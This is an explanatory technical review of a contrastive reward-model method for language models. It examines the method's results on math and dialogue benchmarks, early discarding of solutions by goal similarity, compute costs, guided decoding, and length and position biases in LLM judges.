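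A contrastive model with a small neural network as its head, instead of a single linear layer, is the closest thing to a second run. It also beat the ordinary model on all seven sets, by 0.075 on MATH and 0.080 on svamp but by only 0.002 on GSM-Hard and 0.005 on mawps. This makes it less likely that the contrastive gains came from one lucky run. But both comparisons use the same ordinary model, so an unusually bad run of that model would have inflated every gain in the table.

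In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of computing a reward from the same language model. They tested six language models with three seeds per configuration and found that seemingly minor design choices can substantially change how a reward model generalises. A result from one language model and one seed therefore needs repeating before anyone relies on its exact size.

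### Scores for unfinished solutions

The contrastive loss acts on points throughout an answer, so one would expect it to help most before the answer is complete. To test this, Nath and colleagues cut solutions at every tenth of their length, scored the part before each cut with the head, and computed the AUROC against the correctness of the finished solution. They had 50 sampled solutions to each GSM8K and MATH problem. They computed each AUROC using one solution per problem, then plotted the mean of the 50 AUROCs at each cut.

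For both models, the AUROC tends to rise as more of the solution becomes visible. The contrastive model's AUROC is higher at most cuts and has fewer large drops, while the ordinary model's fluctuates from one cut to the next. This fluctuation is unsurprising because the ordinary model's loss doesn't directly constrain any score before the last token. The other five test sets, which have a single answer per problem, show the same general pattern.

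An AUROC above 0.5 halfway through a solution does not by itself show that a reward model can forecast whether the solution will succeed. The model receives the problem as well as the partial solution, so it could give higher scores to easy problems before the first line of the solution. Many of the failing solutions may also contain their fatal mistake by the halfway point. A test of forecasting would compare solutions to the same problem and include only those without an error up to the cutoff, but the curves reflect neither restriction. Their error bars show variation between the 50 sets of sampled solutions, not between problems or training runs.

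The curves still show that, in practice, the contrastive model gives more dependable scores for unfinished solutions, whether those scores reflect difficulty, a visible mistake or a real forecast.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

For dialogue, Nath and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset, in which each conversation comes with a preferred and a rejected reply. On about 8,550 test pairs, the ordinary model scored the preferred reply higher 68.2% of the time and the contrastive model 70.5%, a difference of roughly 200 pairs. Both replies in a pair answer the same conversation, so offsets between prompts don't affect the result.

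The standard error of each percentage is about 0.5 points. Both models judged the same pairs, so only the pairs on which they disagreed affect the gain. If they disagreed on 20% of the pairs, the 95% interval for the gain would run from 1.4 to 3.2 points. If the two results were independent, it would run from 0.9 to 3.7 points. The gain is therefore probably not due to the choice of test pairs, but the paper again lists only one training seed, so the gain could still depend on the seed.

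Errors in the preference labels limit how high the accuracy can go, which may be one reason the gain of 2.3 points looks small next to the 0.09 on MATH. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) puts the noise in human preference data at around 20 to 30%. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would score only 75%. The two models would then agree with the true preferences in about 86% and 91% of cases, a gain of 4.6 points.

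### Gains without a distant future state

A regulariser is an addition to training that discourages a network from relying on accidental features of its data. The contrastive loss may work partly as a regulariser, since it trains the representations on a second task. If so, other regularisers should produce similar gains.

Yang and colleagues tested one that also acts on the hidden states. The head of a reward model starts with random weights, and training it can distort representations that the language model learned earlier. To limit this damage, they kept the original output layer, which predicts the next token, next to the head. In the version they recommend, the output layer has to keep assigning high probability to the preferred answers. With a weight $\alpha$, the combined loss is

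$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ranking}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}.$$

$L_{\text{text}}$ involves no future beyond the next token. Yet on test pairs from the same source as the training data, it raised the accuracy of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model from 68.8% to 71.5% with 40,000 training pairs, and from 72.1% to 73.2% with 400,000. The 2.3-point gain in the Helpful-Harmless experiment, which used 169,352 training pairs, lies between these gains of 2.7 and 1.1 points, so a generic regulariser could plausibly account for it.

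Gains on reasoning tasks were larger. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, has a Reasoning category that includes pairs of correct and faulty code. The text loss raised accuracy in this category from 69.5% to 79.2% for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 86.4% to 92.3% for a Llama 3 8B model. These gains are in pairwise accuracy, not AUROC, so they are only loosely comparable with the mathematics results. Still, a reward model can improve by several points on reasoning without any training target more than one token ahead.

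One detail of the mathematics results does not fit this explanation well. A loss that preserves general knowledge should help most on unfamiliar data, as Yang and colleagues found. After training on the 400,000 pairs, their Gemma model's accuracy rose by 6.4 points on a different set of preference pairs, compared with 1.1 points on familiar ones. The contrastive loss instead helped more on the familiar GSM8K and MATH, with gains of 0.047 and 0.090, than on the other five sets, where the gain averaged 0.038. This evidence is weak, however, because even GSM8K and MATH were partly unfamiliar. The training solutions came from Mixtral and the test solutions from CodeLlama.

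A more specific explanation comes from how the ranking loss treats pairs that look alike. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyse the size of the update that one training pair produces. With $d$ for the difference between the two scores, the update to the head's weights has the size

$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)\,\lVert h^w - h^l\rVert,$$

where $h^w$ and $h^l$ are the final representations of the preferred and the dispreferred answer. The first factor measures how wrong the model is, and the second is the distance between the representations. Suppose the model misorders two pairs equally, with $d=-0.5$, so that the first factor is 0.62. If the representations are 10 units apart in one pair and 2 in the other, the updates are 6.2 and 1.2. The second pair, which the model finds harder to tell apart, produces the weaker correction.

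Two solutions to the bakery problem that differ only in "68 × 3" and "68 × 12" are a natural example of such a pair. Xie and colleagues found that pairs in the Reasoning category have the smallest distances on RewardBench and produce the weakest updates. To correct this, they divide each pair's loss by its distance and multiply it by a running average of the distances. In four experiments with models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, this raised Reasoning accuracy by 3.3 to 7.6 points.

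The contrastive loss could have a similar effect. It pushes the representations of good and bad answers apart, and the greater distance makes the updates from the ranking loss larger. A gain produced this way would not involve forecasting. Nath and colleagues do not report the distances, so this remains a hypothesis. An easy test would be to apply the reweighting of Xie and colleagues to the same mathematics pairs and see how much of the gain appears.

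Whether an extra loss helps depends on its content. When Nath and colleagues drew the negative examples from arbitrary answers, which could belong to other problems, the average AUROC over the seven sets fell to 0.751, compared with 0.772 for the ordinary model and 0.819 for the standard method. A likely reason is that a network can satisfy this version of the loss by recognising which problem a text belongs to, without judging the solution. *Joint Reward Modeling* describes a similar failure in reward models for edited images.

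The models in *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) learned from written explanations as well as rankings. They improved when the explanations matched their samples and became substantially worse when the explanations came from other samples.

In another experiment, Nath and colleagues replaced the individual later point with an average over all answers in the training batch, so every unfinished answer had the same good and bad targets. The AUROC on MATH hardly changed, at 0.707 compared with 0.708, and the average over the seven sets was 0.805. At least on MATH, a general contrast between good and bad answers was enough, and the reward model did not need to learn which particular state would follow. On algebra222, GSM-Hard and mawps, however, the averaged version was no better than the ordinary model, so the individual targets may help there, if the difference isn't noise.

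How well researchers tune the ordinary model also matters. Yang and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both trained the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on data from the same collection. Yang and colleagues' ordinary model reached 65.3% on Reasoning after 400,000 pairs, while Xie and colleagues' reached 75.4% after only 80,000, following an extensive search for the best learning rate. That gap is larger than most of the gains in either paper. Label smoothing, which makes the training labels less certain, led to a gain of 12 points in the first paper but a loss of 3 in the second. Nath and colleagues tried three weights for the contrastive loss but describe no comparable search for the ordinary model.

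Both models in their comparison share the same data and starting point, which avoids another common problem. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared several recent reward models for robots under the same condition. A simple triplet loss, which pulls an example towards a matching one and away from a mismatched one, outperformed the newer methods. The language experiments don't include a similarly simple baseline.

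### How researchers test reward models now

The results and most of the models date from 2024, and testing has changed since then. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark of the same name in March of that year, with pairs of answers on chat, reasoning and safety. Nath and colleagues did not use it. By October, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had presented evidence that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results when developers used the reward models for training. The paper introduced a larger benchmark, PPE, to predict those results better.

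Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) responded with *RewardBench 2*, which uses new prompts written by people. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original, and the scores correlate strongly with performance in later use. Most cases contain one good answer and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026), so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Small models can score far lower on the new benchmark. The ordinary Gemma model of Xie and colleagues, for example, averaged 72.3% on RewardBench but only 30.1% on RewardBench 2. Their reweighting added 1.3 points on RewardBench and 4.1 on RewardBench 2, so the size of a gain on an old benchmark does not reliably predict its size on a new one.

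*Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists five widely recognised benchmarks: the two versions of RewardBench, PPE, RMB and RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle changes in content. For mathematics, the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) describes AceMath-RewardBench, in which a reward model has to identify correct solutions among several candidates. This would be a useful test of the contrastive model, because comparing candidates for the same problem removes the offsets between problems. ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can locate the first faulty step, would be suitable for testing the contrastive model's scores for unfinished solutions.

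Many newer competing reward models are generative, meaning they write an assessment before giving a verdict. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), models with a numerical head did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved only marginally up to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. Researchers have so far shown gains from the contrastive loss only at the smaller size, and it is unknown whether larger models would also benefit.

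No one seems to have independently replicated the contrastive reward model or reported results for it on RewardBench 2 or the other newer benchmarks. Nikulkov's 2026 comparison of methods for scoring partial answers did not include it. The rival methods there were an ordinary reward model, one that derives its scores from a language model's probabilities, and one that smooths its scores over time. Repeating the original comparison with several random seeds would not be expensive, since Nath and colleagues published their code and training one of their reward models took six to seven hours on a single machine with eight GPUs.

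## Discarding unpromising solutions while they are being written

Majority voting makes a language model more accurate but takes a lot of computation. The model writes many solutions to the same problem, and the most common final answer is chosen. A solution that goes wrong in its second line takes as much computation as a good one. If goal similarity falls when a solution goes wrong, a program could stop generating that solution immediately and leave it out of the vote.

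Nath and colleagues tested this idea on GSM8K and MATH. Accuracy rose, and on MATH more than half of the tokens were unnecessary. However, in an experiment in the paper's appendix, the reward model's ordinary score gave the same accuracy. Goal similarity's added benefit is early stopping, and the reported savings don't include the compute used to run the reward model.

### How the filter works

For each test problem, Nath and colleagues took 50 solutions that OpenMathInstruct-1 had already sampled from the tuned CodeLlama model. They ran the contrastive reward model on each solution and computed the goal similarity at every token, using the averaged goal state. They discarded any solution whose similarity fell below zero at any token, then took a vote over the answers from the rest.

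The faulty solution to the bakery problem is a short Python program. The similarity turns negative where the program wrongly multiplies by 12, which according to Scale AI is in the fifth line of the response. Even if the rest of the program were correct, the total would be $1,306 instead of $694. A filter running during generation would stop the model at that line, before it wrote the rest of the program.

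In another example, 20% of the students in a dance class take contemporary dance, 25% of the remaining students take jazz, and the rest take hip-hop. Jazz therefore accounts for 25% of 80%, or 20% of the class, which leaves 60% for hip-hop. The faulty solution adds the 25% directly to the 20%. Both numbers appear in the problem, so the only mistake is adding them, and the similarity changes at that step.

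The method does not always work this well. In one of the paper's examples of noisy similarity, John drives away from home for 3 hours at 60 miles per hour and then turns around. He spends 2 hours in standstill traffic, then drives for half an hour at 30 miles per hour and an hour and a half at 80. He was 180 miles away and has come back 15 + 120 = 135 miles, so he is 45 miles from home. The similarity does not single out the logical error in the model's solution.

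The paper shows four successful examples and two noisy ones, but does not report how often the first negative value coincides with the first mistake. The filter does not need that much precision, because a solution whose similarity falls below zero one line after the mistake is still excluded from the vote.

### What the vote gains and what the filter throws away

On GSM8K, majority-vote accuracy rose from 84.8% to 86.0%, or about 16 more of the 1,319 problems. On MATH, it rose from 55.6% to 59.6%, or about 200 more of the 5,000. The filter discarded 35.9% of the solutions on GSM8K and 65.6% on MATH. Of the solutions it kept, 84.0% were correct on GSM8K, up from 74.9%, and 52.0% were correct on MATH, up from 40.2%.

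These averages also show roughly how many correct solutions the filter discards. Out of 50 solutions to a MATH problem, about 20 are correct and 30 incorrect. The filter keeps about 17, of which 9 are correct, so it discards about 72% of the incorrect solutions and 55% of the correct ones. On GSM8K the figures are 59% and 28%. The true figures may differ somewhat because this calculation treats all solutions as one pool. Voting can still work after such losses because the correct answer only needs to be the most common one, but the filter would be a poor choice for someone who samples only one or two solutions.

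Nath and colleagues report that stopping generation at the first negative value would have saved 25.5% of the tokens on GSM8K and 55.6% on MATH. They calculated these savings from finished solutions.

The savings also indicate how early the negative values come. If discarded solutions are as long as the others, generation stops on average 29% of the way through a discarded solution on GSM8K and 15% on MATH. If they are longer, it stops somewhat later. At 15%, many solutions have hardly begun their calculations. The similarity may already reflect a bad plan at that point, or it may just reflect a hard problem. Part of the savings on MATH may come from problems that the model almost never solves, because giving up on them saves many tokens and barely lowers accuracy.

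### The same accuracy from the ordinary score

In the appendix experiment, Nath and colleagues ranked the same 50 solutions by the reward head's ordinary score and took a vote among only the highest-ranked ones. They did this with both the contrastive reward model and the one trained on the ranking loss alone.

| Solutions that vote | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
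| Those that pass the goal-similarity filter | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Top 5 by the contrastive model's score | 86.2% | 59.7% |
| Top 10 by the contrastive model's score | 86.2% | 59.5% |
| Top 25 by the contrastive model's score | 85.5% | 57.8% |
| Top 5 by the ordinary model's score | 84.3% | 54.0% |
| Top 10 by the ordinary model's score | 85.2% | 56.0% |
| Top 25 by the ordinary model's score | 85.8% | 56.5% |

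A vote among the contrastive model's top five solutions is about as accurate as a vote among the solutions that pass the filter. The accuracies differ by 0.1 points on MATH, or about five problems, and by 0.2 points on GSM8K, or about three problems. Comparing every token with a goal state therefore does not improve accuracy once the solutions are complete.

The contrastive training seems to help. With the ordinary model, a vote among the top five is less accurate than a vote among all 50, and even its best result on MATH is 3.2 points below the contrastive model's. The accuracy gain thus comes from a better reward model, and using either of that model's two outputs produces it.

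Goal similarity and the head's score are also nearly the same signal. Nath and colleagues found a correlation of 0.983 to 0.988 between them on partial GSM8K solutions, at every point from 20% to 80% of the length. This is expected because a linear head and a cosine with a fixed goal both measure how far the same vector points in some direction. When they replaced the linear head with a small neural network, the correlation fell to between 0.870 and 0.921.

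A program could probably also use the ordinary score to stop solutions early, although Nath and colleagues did not test this. It would need a threshold, because the zero point of the ordinary score is arbitrary. Cosine similarity has a natural zero, so the filter worked without a search for a threshold.

### Counting the reward model's computation

The reported savings include only the tokens that the language model writes. Filtering during generation also requires a second model, with about 7 billion parameters, to read each of these tokens. The two models are nearly the same size, so reading a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one.

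Let $s$ be the share of tokens saved and $c$ the cost of scoring a token relative to writing it. The total cost, relative to majority voting without a reward model, is

$$(1-s)(1+c).$$

With $c=1$, filtering on MATH takes 2 × 0.444 = 0.89 times as much computation as letting every solution finish, a saving of 11% instead of 55.6%. On GSM8K it takes 2 × 0.745 = 1.49 times as much. The filter has to remove more than half of the tokens to save any computation.

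The filter compares better on time than on computation, because a language model must write tokens one after another, while a reward model can read a block of 50 in a single pass. Reading in blocks does let a failing solution run a little longer. The filter also compares better against the top-five vote, which needs all 50 complete solutions and a score for each. At equal accuracy, the filter saves 25.5% and 55.6% of the vote's combined writing and reading. It is therefore useful mainly to someone who would run the reward model anyway.

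The experiment does not test sampling 22 solutions instead of 50, which would also save 56% of the tokens and need no reward model. Since each additional vote tends to help less than the one before, 22 solutions might give almost the same accuracy as 50. They would probably not reach 59.6% on MATH, but a claim about efficiency requires beating this baseline.

### Which goal state works best

The filter depends on the goal state, the vector that represents a good ending. Nath and colleagues built goal states by averaging 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 preferred training answers, drawing three random samples at each size. As the number of answers in the average grew, the filter discarded more solutions, while the share of correct ones among the rest stayed about the same. This fits the idea that averaging cancels out details specific to individual problems.

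They also built some goal states from dispreferred answers alone and others from preferred and dispreferred answers together. They conclude that including dispreferred answers makes the filter worse. If good and bad endings do lie in opposite directions, a goal state made only from bad ones would lead the filter to keep the wrong solutions.

A goal state made only from final tokens could favour texts merely because they are almost complete. To test the choice of the last token, Nath and colleagues used a random token from each answer instead. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 86.0% to 85.9%. On MATH, it fell from 59.6% to 57.3%, and the share of kept solutions that were correct fell from 52.0% to 45.3%.

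The random-token goal still beat the plain vote on MATH by 1.7 points, so resemblance to a finished answer can't fully explain the gain. Nath and colleagues suggest that the last token works better because it carries the most information about what a good, complete answer looks like. The ranking loss also applies directly only to that token, which may make good and bad answers easiest to tell apart there.

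### Stopping by partial reward

Other researchers have since stopped weak solutions early without a contrastive objective. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses an existing process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Normally the language model writes several candidates for the next step in full, the reward model scores them, and only the best continue. Cheshmi and colleagues instead score the candidates after their first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, drop three quarters of them, and have the language model complete the rest.

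They claim 1.4 to 9 times less computation with no loss of accuracy, and unlike Nath and colleagues, they count the reward model's computation in the total. With 32 candidates, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter reward model, scoring took 84% of the computation on a set of SAT math questions. Discarding unpromising candidates after 64 tokens cut the total by 69%, and accuracy rose from 47.2% to 51.0%.

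Discarding candidates early did lower accuracy for the other language model, a 3-billion-parameter Llama. With four candidates and a cut after 32 tokens, its accuracy fell from 37.1% to 30.8% on the SAT questions and from 46.2% to 39.6% on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems. Cutting after 128 tokens instead reduced these losses to 2.6 and 0.7 points. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to writing style. They say Qwen explores more and produces many weak candidates, while Llama's leading candidates are usually good from the start, so there is less to gain from dropping candidates.

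Their justification for early scoring is that partial scores correlate strongly with the score of the completed step, at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. But their own simple model of this correlation involves no forecasting. It treats the final score as a sum of independent contributions from $L$ tokens and the partial score as the sum over the first $\tau$. The correlation is then

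$$\rho = \sqrt{\tau/L}.$$

Halfway through, that gives a correlation of 0.71, although the first half contains no information about the second. The correlation comes entirely from the tokens that both sums share. A high correlation between partial and final scores is therefore enough to justify stopping some candidates, but it is not evidence that a reward model predicts how the text will continue.

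### Stopping by the language model's own confidence

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, need no reward model. At each token, a language model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, and they compute its confidence from the $k$ most probable ones:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_i(j).$$

Despite the minus sign in the formula, high confidence values mean that one token dominates. With $k=2$, confidence is 0.69 when both tokens have a probability of 0.5. It rises to 2.65 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.005, because the logarithm of 0.005 is strongly negative.

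For every problem, the model first writes 16 complete solutions. Fu and colleagues average its confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and note the lowest average in each solution. In the stricter version, the program stops any new solution whose average falls below the level that the best 10% of the first 16 reached. The program also stops sampling once one answer has 95% of the confidence-weighted vote.

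On four sets of competition problems, the stricter version used between 43.8% and 84.7% fewer tokens than a majority vote over 512 solutions. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it saved 77.9% of the tokens on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, and accuracy rose from 86.7% to 92.5%. In a few cases accuracy fell by about a point. Part of the saving comes from ending the vote early, which Nath and colleagues did not try. These savings are also calculated from stored solutions, but here the signal requires almost no extra computation, since the language model already computes the probabilities.

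The averaging window would matter for goal similarity too. Suppose a good solution's similarity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling below zero by accident at each token, independently of the other tokens. A 200-token solution then has a 2% chance of being wrongly discarded, while a 35,000-token solution from a recent reasoning model has a 97% chance. Reasoning models also try wrong approaches and abandon them, so a real mistake along the way doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong. Discarding a solution at the first token with negative similarity suits the short programs of the 2024 experiment but would probably fail on reasoning models' solutions.

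### Saving tokens and saving time

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, reran the confidence method and measured running times with 64 solutions per problem on one GPU. They found that writing fewer tokens does not always produce a faster answer. On a code-comprehension test, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 24% fewer tokens with confidence-based stopping than with plain majority voting, but took 37% longer.

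They identify memory as the main bottleneck. Each unfinished solution stores intermediate results on the GPU, and when the memory is full, some solutions have to wait. Waiting took about 40% of the time in one of their measurements. Their method therefore discards the lowest-scoring solution whenever memory runs out. On the 2025 AIME, it wrote 34% more tokens than the confidence method but finished in 28% less time. Its accuracy was 88.3%, compared with 90.0% for the confidence method. Running a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model on the same GPU would make the memory problem worse.

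In this method, a small two-layer network computes the scores from the language model's last-layer representation at the end of each paragraph. Liang and colleagues trained the network on 5,000 correct and 5,000 incorrect solutions, labeling every step by whether the whole solution was correct. Although the language model had no contrastive training, its representations early in a solution already distinguished solutions that ended correctly from those that did not. The representations therefore provide useful information about success without a separate reward model.

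In *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning*, Bi, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of signal for choosing which partial solutions to finish. Four language models each started 64 solutions per problem, and after 2,048 tokens the researchers used each signal to choose eight to finish. On average, choosing at random leaves the share of correct solutions unchanged. In 16 comparisons (four models on four mathematics tests), a separate trained judge did better than random choice in only 8, the model's confidence in 10, and a small trained module inside the language model in all 16.

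Bi and colleagues designed the winning module, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The module was also trained on direct estimates of the value function, which are more informative than a contrastive reward model's training data. Bi and colleagues obtained these estimates by sampling, for example, 32 continuations of each partial solution. This requires a lot of sampling in advance, whereas Nath and colleagues needed only pairs of finished solutions. The filter from Nath and colleagues belongs with the separate judges in this classification, but Bi and colleagues did not include it in their main comparison.

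## Choosing among continuations by their similarity to a goal

The filter for mathematics solutions can only discard text that the language model has already written, while guided decoding uses similarity to the goal to help choose which text the answer continues from. Nath and colleagues tested guided decoding on general questions. GPT-4 compared the guided answers with those of a fine-tuned baseline on several qualities, and chose the guided answers in 55 to 61% of comparisons, depending on the quality. The two systems differ in both the language model and the guide, so the experiment doesn't show how much the learned representations contributed.

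### Scoring a chunk of text

The decoding method comes from Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Evaluation Guided Beam Search for Reasoning*. Their language model proposes several versions of the next step of a solution. Each version has a probability under the language model and a confidence between 0 and 1 that the step is correct. To get the confidence, they ask the same language model a multiple-choice question about the step and take the probability of the option that means "correct". With $s^t$ for step $t$, $P$ for the probability and $C$ for the confidence, a partial solution of $T$ steps has the score

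$$\mathcal{E}(s^{1:T}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(s^t \mid x, s^{1:t-1})^{\lambda}\; C(s^t)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ (unrelated to the weight of the contrastive loss) balances the two. The search keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, samples new steps for each, and repeats.

Nath and colleagues replace the confidence with goal similarity. Llama 3 8B Instruct writes two candidates for the next chunk, of up to 52 tokens each. The reward model reads them and computes the goal similarity of the text so far. The goal state here is a *prototype*, an average over a few highly rated answers. Nath and colleagues give probability and confidence equal weight ($\lambda = 0.5$).

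One of their test questions asks what type of poem a surreal passage about burning locusts and a man carrying a baby comes from. Suppose one candidate is "This text is a prose poem." and the other adds a definition of a prose poem. With invented numbers, the short candidate has a probability of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, so its score is √(0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45. The long one has a probability of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.7, so its score is √(0.3 × 0.7) = 0.46. The search keeps the long candidate, even though the short one is more probable under the language model.

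In practice, the similarity may rarely have this much influence. The probability of a chunk is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences compound. If the tokens of one 50-token candidate have an average probability of 0.90 and those of another 0.88, the first candidate is about three times as probable. If the first has a similarity of 0.4 and the second 0.7, the second gains only a factor of 1.75, which is too little to reverse the order. Averaging over tokens would reduce this effect, but the paper doesn't mention doing this.

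Nath and colleagues also sample at a temperature of 0.2, which makes probable tokens even more probable. If two tokens would normally have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the model now picks the first 98.6% of the time. Two samples would differ at such a point in only about 3% of cases, compared with 42% at the normal temperature. If a chunk had ten such points and no other variation, the two candidates would be identical about 75% of the time, leaving nothing to choose between. Xie, Kawaguchi and colleagues used 16 samples by default and 2 only to save computation. Their gains were smaller on tasks where the language model was already confident, which they attribute to a lack of variety among the candidates.

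Another problem is that goal similarity can be negative, whereas the original confidence is a probability. If two candidates both have a similarity of −0.5 and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, multiplying gives −0.25 and −0.05, so the less probable text scores higher. Two consecutive chunks with negative similarities would have a positive product. Rescaling the cosine to lie between 0 and 1 would fix this, but the paper describes no such step. Its printed formula is also unclear, since it multiplies by a weight that the experiment sets to 0, which would make every score zero if taken literally.

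### The prototype and the baseline

The highly rated answers come from the *HelpSteer* dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). A 43-billion-parameter model at Nvidia wrote up to four answers to each of 10,459 prompts. Human annotators then rated every answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness (all relevant facts and no errors), coherence (consistent and clear expression), complexity (how much expertise the answer requires) and verbosity (how much detail it contains).

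According to the paper's main text, the prototype is the average representation of 20 answers that score highly on helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. Nath and colleagues left out verbosity because they feared that averaging would lose the information needed to recognize it. They had trained the reward model on the Helpful-Harmless dataset, not on HelpSteer's ratings, so the system's preference for complexity comes only from the choice of examples.

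The baseline is Llama 3 fine-tuned on the same examples. It also uses guided decoding, but the fine-tuned model estimates its own confidence in an additional step. Both systems therefore search among candidates and draw on the same HelpSteer answers.

Fine-tuning on so few examples could easily make a capable model worse, and the paper doesn't list the training settings. HelpSteer answers are also short, averaging 497 characters, or roughly 80 words. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which introduces a successor dataset, describes the original answers as terse. Fine-tuning on them may therefore have made Llama 3's answers shorter. If so, the unmodified model might also beat the baseline on complexity, without any guide.

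### Win rates and advertised gains

Nath and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the two systems' outputs on HelpSteer's test set of about 1,790 examples. For each quality, GPT-4 was prompted to output a single token, 0 or 1, to indicate the better answer. They ran it five times per example, took the majority and dropped the few cases in which its output was not in the required format.

| Quality | Prototype-guided wins | Baseline wins | Gap between the two | Above an even split |
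|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 54.8% | 45.2% | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| Correctness | 56.1% | 43.9% | 12.2 | 6.1 |
| Coherence | 58.3% | 41.8% | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Complexity | 60.8% | 39.2% | 21.6 | 10.8 |

The paper's abstract claims that the method improves helpfulness by 9.6% and complexity by 21.6%. These figures are the gaps in the fourth column, not increases on a rating scale. For helpfulness, GPT-4 preferred the guided answer in about 55% of comparisons, when two equally good systems would each win 50%.

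A win rate also doesn't show how large the differences are. The guided answers could have won 60.8% of the comparisons on complexity by a little or by a lot. Wang, Dong and colleagues had used separate automatic measures for most of these qualities, including a school-grade formula for complexity and the number of characters for verbosity. Applying those two measures to the stored outputs would have shown how much more complex and how much longer the guided answers were.

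If the 1,790 examples were independent, the 95% interval for the helpfulness win rate would be 52.5 to 57.1%. But HelpSteer has about 3.5 answers per prompt. If the test set is grouped in the same way, it contains only about 500 prompts, and the interval widens to about 50.4 to 59.2%. The helpfulness advantage would then be barely distinguishable from zero, while the complexity advantage would remain clear.

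### The printed examples

Nath and colleagues print five pairs of answers, and the guided answer is longer in every pair. For the poem question, the baseline gave the six-word answer quoted above. The guided model used 31 words, adding that a prose poem combines elements of prose and poetry in an imaginative style. Nath and colleagues describe the guided answer as more complex and no less correct. By HelpSteer's definitions, though, it looks more verbose rather than more complex, since the extra clause takes no special expertise to write.

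The other examples are less favorable. Asked about pounds and ounces, the baseline wrongly calls the ounce a unit of volume. The guided answer gives the right conversions but then assigns the pound to the metric system, although Nath and colleagues call the answer correct. In an answer about the 2008 financial crisis, the guided model makes the same statement about regulation and lending three times. Asked to correct the spelling in a passage about slot machines, the guided model leaves misspellings such as "bankrup" and "strategis" in place.

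Several of the longer answers also seem to be out of order. The baseline's answer on the crisis breaks off mid-sentence after about 50 tokens, close to the chunk limit, and only then introduces its subject. The guided answer on slot machines ends with the sentence that opened the original passage. The software probably moved the first chunk to the end, either during decoding or when saving the text. Nath and colleagues cite the break in the baseline's answer as an example of poor coherence. If GPT-4 judged the texts in this form, the coherence result partly reflects which system's answers the reordering damaged less.

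### Length, position and the judge

If language models used as judges favor longer answers, the guided system could win just by writing longer ones. Recent measurements disagree about how common this bias is. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. The study used a single set of instructions for the judges, so the result may not apply to other instructions.

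Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a more controlled test. He expanded 50 answers to about 2.8 times their length in a way that should lead an unbiased judge to declare a tie. His score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. The three models that strongly preferred longer answers all had correlations near zero in the test by Norman and colleagues. Natural pairs differ in many ways besides length, so a correlation across them can miss a bias that appears when only the length changes.

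GPT-4o showed almost no length bias in either test, which is mildly reassuring about the 2024 experiment. But neither study included the older GPT-4 or had models judge which answer was more complex. A judge might well favor longer answers when rating complexity even if it doesn't when rating quality. The judge also couldn't declare a tie, so any slight leaning would decide the comparison. Soumik found that most models had a larger bias towards markdown formatting than towards length, but this probably matters less here because the printed answers are all plain prose.

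The order of the answers could matter as well, and the paper doesn't say whether it varied. In the test by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o's rate of choosing the first answer was 4.5 points away from an even split, even though every pair appeared in both orders. If GPT-4 had a bias of that size towards the first answer, and the guided answer always came first, the guided system would win about 54.5% of comparisons between equally good systems. That would account for almost all of its advantage on helpfulness, but less than half of its advantage on complexity.

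Taking the majority verdict from five runs of the judge reduces random variation, but it doesn't remove a consistent preference for the first or the longer answer, because that preference affects every run. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs but still had position biases of 19 and 12.5 points.

### Control over a single quality

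Scale AI advertises the method as "fine-grained control" and names correctness and coherence as possible goals. An experiment demonstrating such control would need to test several prototypes and show that their effects differ. A prototype made from complex answers should raise complexity more than it raises the other qualities, and one made from simple answers should lower it.

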